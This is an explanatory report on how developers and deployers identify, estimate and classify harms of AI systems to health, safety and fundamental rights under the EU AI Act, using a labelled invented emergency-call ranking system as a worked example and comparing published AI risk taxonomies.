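# Identifying and Classifying the Harms of AI Systems to Life, Health and Fundamental Rights

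## What are a harm, a hazard and a risk?

Before releasing an AI system, a developer can list the ways it might hurt people, judge how bad and how likely each one is, and use the results to decide what to change. Makers of machines and medical devices have done this for decades. From December 2027 the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require it of developers of systems the Act classes as "high-risk". They will have to look for injuries to health and safety, which engineers are used to counting, and for damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, which lawyers are used to weighing case by case. Most of the vocabulary comes from the engineers. "Harm", "hazard" and "risk" are close to synonyms in everyday speech but have different meanings here, and a developer who mixes them up will often count the wrong thing.

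### An example: ranking emergency calls

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency. (The system and its figures are invented.) It ranks 200,000 calls a year, of which 8,000 are life-threatening. Among the life-threatening calls, it ranks too low 3% of those from callers with limited command of the language (24 of 800) and 1% of those from other callers (72 of 7,200). Human dispatchers see each ranking and can change it, and they correct three in four of these errors. One in six of the uncorrected errors ends in death or permanent injury.

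| Calls per year | Most callers | Callers with limited command of the language | All callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| System ranks too low | 72 | 24 | 96 |
| Dispatchers correct the ranking | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Ranking stays too low | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Death or permanent injury | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The last three rows assume that dispatchers catch errors equally often for both groups and that delay is equally dangerous for both. The first assumption is probably too optimistic, since a dispatcher may also struggle to understand a caller whose speech the model has misrecognized.

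### From hazard to harm

Harm comes last in the chain, and every earlier step depends on what counts as a harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people, damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition does not include rights, so the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had to add them in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), their draft standard for managing risk under the AI Act. A companion draft on record-keeping, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, reprints the new definition, in which harm is injury or damage to health, or "interference with fundamental rights". An interference is an act that limits a right, whether or not the law permits it.

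Under this definition, damage to property counts only when it can lead to an injury or an interference. A burnt-out server, for example, counts if emergency calls go unanswered as a result. The wording is recent and may change again. An October 2025 draft on quality management, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), still counted damage to property and the environment in its own right. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the risk-management draft, lists a public enquiry that closed only on 11 November 2026.

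A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the example, it is a model that misreads accented speech. The model could sit on a test server and hurt nobody, because a hazard can cause harm only when people are exposed to it. The CEN-CENELEC draft on record-keeping counts weaknesses in the system's own security as hazards only if they can themselves cause harm. A flaw that lets an attacker freeze the call queue is therefore a hazard, but one that only exposes the developer's source code probably is not.

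Two more terms describe how the hazard can lead to harm. A man with chest pain calls in a language he speaks badly. The model misses the words that would have put him at the top of the queue, and a busy dispatcher doesn't change the ranking. This sequence of events is the *risk scenario*. The *hazardous situation* is that he is now waiting behind less urgent callers and nobody is aware of the mistake. The harm, if it occurs, is his death or lasting damage to his heart.

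A hazardous situation does not always lead to harm. In five cases out of six, the caller escapes both harms. According to a guest column in the trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021), people who analyse the risks of medical devices often wrongly believe that a hazardous situation always leads to harm.

A model error is even further from being a harm. The example system makes 96 errors a year on life-threatening calls, and four people die or suffer permanent injury. Dispatchers, ambulance crews and luck account for the difference. The law firm DLA Piper (2024), summarising a draft by an international forum of medical-device regulators, describes the same gap in medical software, where hazards are often "information based". The software gives a user incorrect information, and what the user then does causes the injury. A developer therefore can't infer much from an error rate alone about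 how many people will get hurt. A model with twice as many errors could even be less dangerous, if dispatchers found its errors easier to spot.

The system could also cause harm when all its rankings are correct. It handles what callers reveal about their health, and its developer could interfere with their privacy by keeping every recording indefinitely.

The line between error and harm is less clear for rights than for injuries. Under a note in the CEN-CENELEC definition, an interference counts whether or not the person concerned is aware of it. Dispatchers correct the rankings of the 18 callers with limited command of the language. None of these callers is injured by the ranking, and most will never hear of it, but the system served their group worse than other callers. A lawyer could argue that this is already discrimination. Even then, the harm would be the unequal service rather than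 the wrong ranking itself, because the same wrong ranking on a test recording treats nobody unequally.

People who do this work also disagree about which link in the chain of events to call the "hazard". The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a blog post about medical devices, gives the example of a program that displays the wrong medication because of a software bug, and a patient is harmed. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication all fit the standard definition because each is a potential source of harm. The post offers a stricter definition, in which the hazard is the last link before the hazardous situation. In the example of the model that has trouble with accented speech, that hazard would be the low ranking. Calling the trouble with accented speech the hazard seems just as defensible, and it identifies something the developer can repair. A team needs to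 pick one convention and keep to it, or two people will record the same danger under different names.

According to another column in Outsourced Pharma (2021), one hazardous situation can lead to several harms of different severity, and one harm can arise from several hazardous situations. The number of combinations therefore grows quickly. A late ambulance can lead to death, permanent injury or half an hour of pain and fear. A caller can also die for a reason unrelated to accents, such as a crash of the whole system.

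### Risk, probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This is the second of the Act's 68 original definitions, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the definition. The wording is standard in product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses almost the same definition, and the EU railway agency (ERA) takes a similar one for its glossary entry *Risk* from the EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety.

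The EU AI Act defines 68 terms, but "harm" is not one of them. The closest is "serious incident", which includes incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to death, serious harm to health or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters for a system that only sorts a queue of patients, because any harm it causes to their health would be indirect.

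Probability here means the probability of the harm, which is much smaller than the probability of an error. ISO/IEC break it into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the example, 8,000 life-threatening calls a year supply the exposure and the low ranking is the event. The dispatcher's correction, or an ambulance that arrives in time anyway, is what avoids the harm. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has an annex with a simpler version, which Outsourced Pharma describes. It multiplies the probability that a hazardous situation occurs (P1) by the probability that the situation then leads to harm (P2):

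$$P = P_1 \times P_2 = \frac{24}{8{,}000} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

An analyst could instead say that the hazardous situation begins as soon as the system ranks a call too low, before any dispatcher has looked at it. P1 would then be 96 in 8,000. P2 would be 1 in 24, because an error leads to harm only if the dispatcher misses it (one in four) and the delay then proves disastrous (one in six). The product is still 1 in 2,000. The total is the same wherever the analyst draws the line, provided that each factor is counted exactly once. An analyst could easily count the dispatchers' corrections in both P1 and P2 by mistake, which would make the system look four times safer than it is.

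A probability also needs a stated base. One in 2,000 life-threatening calls, one in 50,000 calls of any kind, and four people a year all describe the same fact, but they do not sound equally alarming. Similarly, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a 40 percent chance of rain means little until the forecaster explains which event the figure describes.

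Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Under a note in the October 2025 CEN-CENELEC draft, severity need not be a number. Developers grade injuries and interferences with rights on different scales.

### Who builds the system, who uses it, and for what

The AI Act divides responsibilities between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. If a software company sells the call-ranking system under its own brand, the company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer. If the ambulance service had commissioned the system and put it into service under its own name, it would be both. The callers, who are neither, are "affected persons" in the CEN-CENELEC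 draft on quality management, a term that also covers people whom the system affects only indirectly.

The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider specifies. In the text that the European Commission publishes, this includes what the provider says in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. A provider that promises "fully automatic triage" in a brochure can therefore widen the purpose it has to assess, even if it tells dispatchers in the manual to check every ranking.

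*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that somebody could have expected. In Guide 51, it results from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The AI Act's definition adds interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose the manual requires a dispatcher to review each ranking, but a short-staffed control room stops doing so. The model and its error rate stay the same, but all 96 errors now go uncorrected. At the same one-in-six rate, 16 people a year die or suffer permanent injury instead of four. Other software could produce the same result with the same model and no human lapse, for instance a scheduling program that dispatches ambulances directly from the ranked list.

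### Two traditions

Product safety developed around products that can burn, crush or poison their users. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, wrote Guide 51 to protect people, property and the environment from all kinds of products. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, applies the same ideas to medical devices, including software, and covers injuries to patients, users and other people.

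Engineers in this tradition aim for tolerable risk, not zero risk. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. ISO and IEC advise against using "safe" as a label because people take it as a guarantee, so they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The CEN-CENELEC draft on AI risk management draws on this tradition. Parts of its introduction follow ISO 14971 almost word for word, and it likewise directs developers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level.

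Human rights law developed mainly to protect people from governments. The EU lists these rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, including dignity, protection of personal data, free expression, non-discrimination and fair trial. Ho-Dac (2023) notes in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Charter is part of primary EU law, so it ranks with the treaties and above ordinary legislation. The practical tool of human rights law is the impact assessment, in which an organisation works out in advance whose rights a plan would affect and how. The AI Act requires certain deployers to carry one out.

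Lawyers in this tradition ask whether an interference is justified. EU lawmakers addressed this question in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent. In the preamble to the amending regulation, they accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They argue, on the standard grounds, that the ban is justified because it has a basis in law, protects the rights of others, respects the essence of the freedoms it limits, and is proportionate.

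This does not quite fit the new definition of harm, which, read literally, also includes justified interferences. Presumably the provider considers justification later, when deciding which risks are acceptable. The CEN-CENELEC draft has an annex on setting criteria for acceptable risks to rights.

Ho-Dac calls health and safety "classic" aims of EU product legislation, but says the AI Act's mention of fundamental rights alongside them is unprecedented. Some legal scholars doubt that this combination can work because they see measuring the value of a right as a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues cite these critics but disagree. They trace the Act's formula for risk to the technical tradition, treat harm as the concept that connects the formula to rights, and think the two can fit together if severity comes first.

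Both traditions cover life and bodily integrity. Death is the worst injury an engineer can record, and the Charter protects the right to life in Article 2 and the right to physical and mental integrity in Article 3. A developer starting from either tradition would therefore list the example's four deaths and permanent injuries a year. An engineer will ask whether four in 8,000 is tolerable and whether a better design could reduce it. Callers with limited command of the language face three times the danger, and a lawyer will ask what could justify the difference between one in 800 for them and one in 2,400 for other callers.

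## What does EU law require, of whom and from when?

Under EU law, the duty to assess an AI system's harms depends mostly on what the system is for. The AI Act bans some uses, attaches a long list of duties to others, which it calls high-risk, and leaves most uses alone. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks only if their systems are high-risk. Under Article 27, some of the organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026, days before both were due to take effect, lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

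### Bans, duties and everything else

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. These are legal categories, and a system's level is not calculated from the probability and severity of harm. A well-built high-risk system may be much safer than a badly built one outside the high-risk category.

Article 5 bans the practices at the top level. There are now nine:

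- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
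- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025, and the ban on intimate images and abuse material since 2 December 2026.

The newest ban, in the European Union's amending regulation, prohibits companies from selling a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also prohibits them from selling one for which the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless they have put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The maker of an ordinary image generator therefore has to consider foreseeable misuse now, even if its product never counts as high-risk.

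Systems at the "limited" level mostly carry duties of transparency, such as marking AI-generated images. The Act leaves the lowest level unregulated.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the first step before classification is to establish whether the software is an AI system as the Act defines it, since some automated decision-making is not, and what purpose the provider has specified. The Commission's *Article 6* page then gives two routes by which a system becomes high-risk.

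The product route relies on the existing EU product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws covers it, or a product in which it is a safety component, and also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that helps control a surgical robot is a typical case.

Lawmakers narrowed this route in July 2026. Software that only serves convenience, efficiency, performance or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore still has to do a small hazard analysis, working out what would happen if its "efficiency tool" failed, before it can tell whether the tool is excluded. Lawmakers also largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements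 into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. This route applies whether or not any product law covers the system. The list includes software that sorts job applications and software that scores borrowers.

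Annex III also covers the emergency-call system from the example. Point 5(d), as reproduced in *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a blog post by the vendor RAYVN, lists systems "intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls", as well as systems that dispatch emergency services or decide who gets help first.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists a close match: software that classifies calls to 112, the European emergency number, to assign urgency and route responders. Another system on the page only flags life-threatening calls in the waiting queue and leaves a human call-taker to decide what to do about them, but the Commission still counts it as high-risk. So the provider in the example could not avoid the high-risk category by pointing out that dispatchers see every ranking and can change it.

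In the Commission's view, point 5(d) does not cover a tool that transcribes emergency calls and picks out relevant keywords, because the tool does not evaluate or classify the call. The point does cover an assistant that transcribes the call and detects keywords suggesting a medical emergency. This distinction is odd because the man with chest pain could wait just as long if the first tool missed the important words and the call-taker relied on the transcript. Unless another entry in the Act covers the first tool, Article 9 does not require its provider to find out how often this happens.

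Some triage software might be high-risk under both Annexes. The Commission limits several of its hospital examples to systems that perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis, presumably because software that does may be a medical device. If a system falls under both Annexes, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the product law's assessment procedure.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

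Not every system on the Annex III list ends up as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies if the provider intends the system for any of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already done
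- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that falls under Annex III

On a natural reading, meeting one of these conditions is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. All four describe the part a system plays in a decision, without mentioning how bad an error would be.

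For example, the Commission treats software that translates benefit applications from a foreign language as exempt because translation, though unavoidable, does not decide whether the applicant is eligible. A mistranslation could still cause an applicant to lose a benefit. The Commission also exempts an emergency tool that shows the commander at the scene where casualties are and what their body temperature is, because it supplies facts without ranking anyone.

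A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including health. Software probably profiles callers if it assesses from a call how ill they are. The system in the example would then be high-risk even if its provider could describe the ranking as preparatory work.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, without needing an authority's prior approval. A provider that claims it must document its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to a national authority on request. The July amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register.

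The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), has a disclaimer that the text is still a draft and open to feedback, so the treatment of transcription tools and translators could still change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), another vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. As of 5 December 2026, there is no sign that it has. The guidelines will not be binding even once adopted, but Secure Privacy expects the authorities to start from them, so a provider that classifies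 its system differently will need good reasons on file.

### What providers must do under Article 9

The provider of a high-risk system must set up and document a risk management system, and maintain it for the whole life of the product. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as amended in July, divides the work into four steps.

The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. For the call-ranking system, these include late ambulances. The provider must also consider harms other than injury, such as worse service for callers with limited command of the language and, if it keeps recordings, intrusion on callers' privacy.

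The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks, and at this step it must include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the provider could foresee that a short-staffed control room would stop reviewing the rankings, it would have to estimate the risks of that too. Article 9 does not prescribe a scale or formula for the estimate.

After release, the provider monitors the system in use and evaluates any other risks this reveals. For instance, control room records could show that dispatchers correct fewer errors for callers with limited command of the language. The provider would have to revise its estimate. Article 9 describes the whole process as continuous and iterative, with regular reviews.

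The last step is to adopt measures against the risks. The provider must eliminate or reduce them through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where it can't eliminate a risk, it adds controls if appropriate, and it gives deployers information and sometimes training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

Providers probably have to reduce the risks of misuse as well as those of intended use, although the drafting is inconsistent. Article 9(5) requires them to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of Article 9(2), which includes estimating the risks of misuse. But Article 9(2) describes the measures as a response to the risks from the identification step, which covers only intended use. Read alone, it would require providers to estimate the risks of misuse but not to reduce them.

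Providers must also test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. The provider in the example could not set its limit at 3% after finding that its system ranks 3% of life-threatening calls from one group too low. Providers also have to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. A company that already manages risks under another EU law, as makers of medical devices do, may combine the two processes.

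Article 9(3) limits the Article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the development or design of the system, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Article therefore doesn't cover a shortage of ambulances, even if callers die because of it. The risk that dispatchers stop checking the rankings is a harder case, but the Article probably covers it. The provider can't hire more dispatchers, but it can design a screen that requires them to confirm each low ranking, and it can tell the ambulance service what is likely to happen without a review.

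A provider can hardly know whether it could reduce a risk before examining it, so Article 9(3) should not shorten the initial search for risks by much. It could matter more at the end, when the provider must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Read literally, Article 9(3) excludes even a grave risk from that judgement, and from the rest of Article 9, if no redesign or warning could reduce it. Lawmakers presumably did not intend this. A careful provider would record such risks anyway, but a less careful one could use the wording as an excuse not to.

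### What deployers must do under Article 27

The provider of the call-ranking system can't know every control room that will use it, so Article 27 requires certain deployers to make their own assessment, called a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA), before they first use a high-risk system.

Many deployers do not have to carry out a FRIA. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry one out when they use a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. An ambulance service using a listed system must therefore carry out a FRIA whether it is a public body or a private company providing a public service. Any deployer, public or private, must also carry one out if it uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. This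 includes a bank that scores borrowers with AI, but not a clothing retailer that sorts job applications with AI, although the retailer's system is also high-risk. Systems that are high-risk only through the product route never require a FRIA.

The assessment must contain six things:

- a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- the period over which it will use the system, and how often
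- the categories of people and groups whom this use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- how the deployer will put human oversight into practice
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain

An ambulance service could add much here that the provider does not know. It can find out which languages people in its area speak, how many dispatchers speak them, and how often the night shift has too few staff for anyone to review a ranking.

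In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing assessment. It must update the information when circumstances change. It must also notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results and submit a completed questionnaire, for which the Commission's AI Office must supply the template. If an authority has allowed a system onto the market early under the Act's emergency procedure, the deployer may be exempt from notifying but must still carry out the assessment.

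EU data protection law already requires many of the same organisations to assess how their use of personal data could harm people. Under the original Act, the FRIA was to "complement" that assessment. Since the July amendment, a deployer may copy the relevant parts of that assessment into the FRIA or just refer to them.

Article 27 has no equivalent of the rule that the remaining risk must be acceptable. A deployer must describe the risks and how it plans to deal with them, but the Article does not require it to abandon a system if the assessment is unfavourable, or to wait for the authority's approval before using one. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still prevent the system's use.

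Individual countries might be able to ask for more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a journal article on the duties of public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 only sets a minimum and that national authorities may scrutinise a system more rigorously before a public body deploys it. It says they cannot ask more of providers, because the Act fully harmonises providers' duties so that AI systems can circulate across the EU. If this is right, an ambulance service in one country might need permission to use the call-ranking system, while one in a neighbouring country might only have to send in a form.

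### When the duties begin

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the bans in Article 5 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, including Articles 9 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I product laws, including Article 9 |
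| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The July amendment delayed the start date for Annex III systems by 16 months and for Annex I systems by a year. The call-ranking system is on the Annex III list, so its provider and the ambulance service have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

They may have longer, because the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the amendment, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling others of the same design without additional obligations. A company that sells its first call-ranking system in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to other ambulance services in 2029 without doing any of the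 work Article 9 requires. Read literally, the rule also exempts those ambulance services from carrying out a FRIA.

Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030. A system intended only for private companies can keep it until its design changes significantly. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change, because providers often retrain their models, and a retrained model can make different errors even when the screens and instructions stay the same.

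### Missing standards and the case for delay

Article 9 leaves each provider to decide how to estimate a risk and when the risk is acceptable. Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. A system that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but without one the provider has to show for itself that its system meets those requirements.

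The standards are more than a year late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

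The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is one of the unfinished standards ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). DIN lists an English-only version of the CEN-CENELEC draft, dated June 2026, as withdrawn. It gives no reason, but a version in German and English followed on 11 September and may simply have replaced it. Providers can already read the bilingual draft, whose public enquiry has closed, and plan around it, but following a draft gives them no presumption of conformity.

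Lawmakers gave the missing standards as a main reason for the delay. In the preamble to the amending regulation, they add that national authorities were also set up late and that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing costs. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission's overdue guidelines played a key role in speeding the amendment through, and that more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. According to the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, *AI Act* (2026), the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. Members approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

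This argument has some merit. A small company that built its own risk process in early 2026 might have had to rebuild it once the standard appeared, and it would have had few authorities to ask in the meantime. But a provider can comply with Article 9 without a standard, and the argument is weakest for providers given the later date, such as makers of medical devices, who have worked with ISO 14971 for years and know how to run such a process. Companies that sell recruitment software mostly have no comparable experience, yet they must be ready eight months earlier.

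The delay leaves the people whom the systems affect with less protection until the requirements apply. Lawmakers' insistence that the amendment does not reduce the level of protection is true only of the final requirements. At four deaths or permanent injuries a year, the call-ranking system would account for about five over the 16 months of delay. Nobody can say how many of these Article 9 would have prevented, and a control room without the system might do worse. But without the delay, the provider would have had to look for the threefold difference between the two groups of callers, which the AI Act does not yet require. Laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety still apply, though none of them requires quite the same search.

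*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If prEN 18228 is delayed again, businesses can make the same case for another postponement in 2027, and lawmakers will have a precedent for granting it.

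## Which harms do existing lists of AI risks name?

Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does not list them. Providers can start from one of the dozens of lists that researchers, companies and public bodies have published, though the lists differ in which risks they cover. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks. The median document covers only eight of the 24 kinds of risk in the collection.

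### What a list is for

A *taxonomy* is a list that sorts risks or harms into defined categories. Its simplest use is to remind developers of risks they may have missed. A developer who has only thought about wrong outputs might see "overreliance" on the list and ask what happens when users stop checking them. Slattery and colleagues suggest going through all 24 of their categories in design reviews.

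A taxonomy also lets people label incidents in the same way. The AI Incident Database collects reports about systems as different as driverless cars and chatbots. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that the lack of a comprehensive structure makes it very difficult to see patterns. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the reports into shared categories. Researchers have done something similar for more than 1,000 documents on AI governance, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). (CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University.)

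Testers can use risk categories to decide what to test. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes how the auditing firm Eticas divides ten broad risks into 21 areas for assessment and 70 narrower test scopes.

### How researchers built the main lists

Slattery and colleagues maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines existing lists of AI risks. The team screened almost 8,000 records, kept 43 documents, and has since added 31 that experts recommended. They copied every risk category from these documents into a database, which has 1,725 entries. Some entries repeat the same risk because the team recorded each document's categories separately. If 40 documents mention loss of privacy, the database has at least 40 entries for it.

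The team sorted the entries by starting with an existing taxonomy and revising it repeatedly until the entries fit. It did this twice because some of the documents classify risks by cause and others by effect.

The *causal taxonomy* classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The documents attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and do not clearly attribute the rest to either. They place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before.

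The *domain taxonomy* sorts risks by effect. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the original version in 2022 as a list of risks from language models. Slattery and colleagues added a domain for failures of AI systems themselves and made other changes. The taxonomy now has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | One of its subdomains | Documents that mention the domain |
|---|---|---|
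| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness | 78% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 77% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 73% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy | 67% |
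| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | 52% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 47% |

The MIT AI Risk Repository keeps changing. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports nine new documents and about 200 new risk categories. The numbering also differs between sources. Subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud on the repository's website (*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*), so a team that files a risk under "4.2" should also record the subdomain's name.

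Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, began with harms, which they define as the adverse experiences people have once a system is in use. They read 172 papers and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped the harms into five types:

- *representational harms*, when a system reinforces stereotypes or demeaning beliefs about a social group
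- *allocative harms*, when it withholds opportunities or resources such as jobs, housing or benefits
- *quality-of-service harms*, when it works worse for some groups than for others
- *interpersonal harms*, when it damages relations between people or communities
- *social system harms*, when it makes society more unequal or less stable

Shelby and colleagues also included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" among their search terms because these terms already dominated the field. The terms are therefore prominent in the result partly because the team searched for them.

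Two other well-known lists are narrower. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary profile of generative AI that covers 12 risks the technology creates or makes worse. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) mentions several of them, including confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), harmful content, and threats to privacy and intellectual property. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, wrote its list for testing chatbots. The 2025 version has 12 "hazard categories", including violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, hate, and specialised advice. Slattery and colleagues count ten of their 24 subdomains in the NIST profile and six in the MLCommons list. A narrower list may suit its purpose, since a chatbot test does not need a category such as "governance failure".

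The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, wanted definitions that governments could share when they record AI incidents. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* says that experts and policymakers deliberated for over 18 months. In the wording that the blog beSpacific reproduces, an *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

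- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Existing lists of AI risks name harms to life, health and rights, but these categories are very broad. Harms to rights could include both a wrongful arrest and a plagiarised song.

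The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published in May 2024, uses "AI hazard" for a potential danger that has not yet led to harm. In the emergency-call example, this might be the night when the model ranked a heart attack too low and a dispatcher noticed in time. In product safety, the hazard in that example is the model itself. MLCommons uses "hazard" for types of unsafe answer. Anyone who copies entries from these lists into an Article 9 file has to check which meaning applies.

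### Why the lists differ

The lists differ partly because they sort risks by different criteria. The MIT causal taxonomy sorts by cause. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which Irigoyen and colleagues summarise, sorts mostly by where the technical problem lies, such as the input or the output. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) sorts by who or what is harmed, with one set of codes for harms to people, such as disease and mental illness, and another for harms to things like financial systems and cultural heritage.

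An engineer looking for something to repair will probably find a list of technical failures most useful. But Shelby and colleagues note that such lists often don't help much in anticipating who or what a failure will harm.

A list can also sort by right. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) breaks each right into more basic ones. In its example, privacy has five components:

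$$\text{privacy} \leftrightarrow \text{data protection} \land \text{autonomy} \land \text{confidentiality} \land \text{dignity} \land \text{control}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a system that violates any one of the five violates privacy. An assessor who looks only for data leaks therefore leaves most of the right unexamined. But the formula is all-or-nothing, so a small loss of control over one's data counts the same as the publication of a full medical record.

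Many lists also mix hazards with harms. Slattery and colleagues say that their domain taxonomy contains both. For example, compromise of privacy is a harm, while lack of robustness is a hazard. In the emergency-call example, "lack of robustness", "unequal performance across groups" and "overreliance" could all apply to the same late ambulance. A developer who copied these categories into a risk register as separate rows and added up the deaths would count the same people three times.

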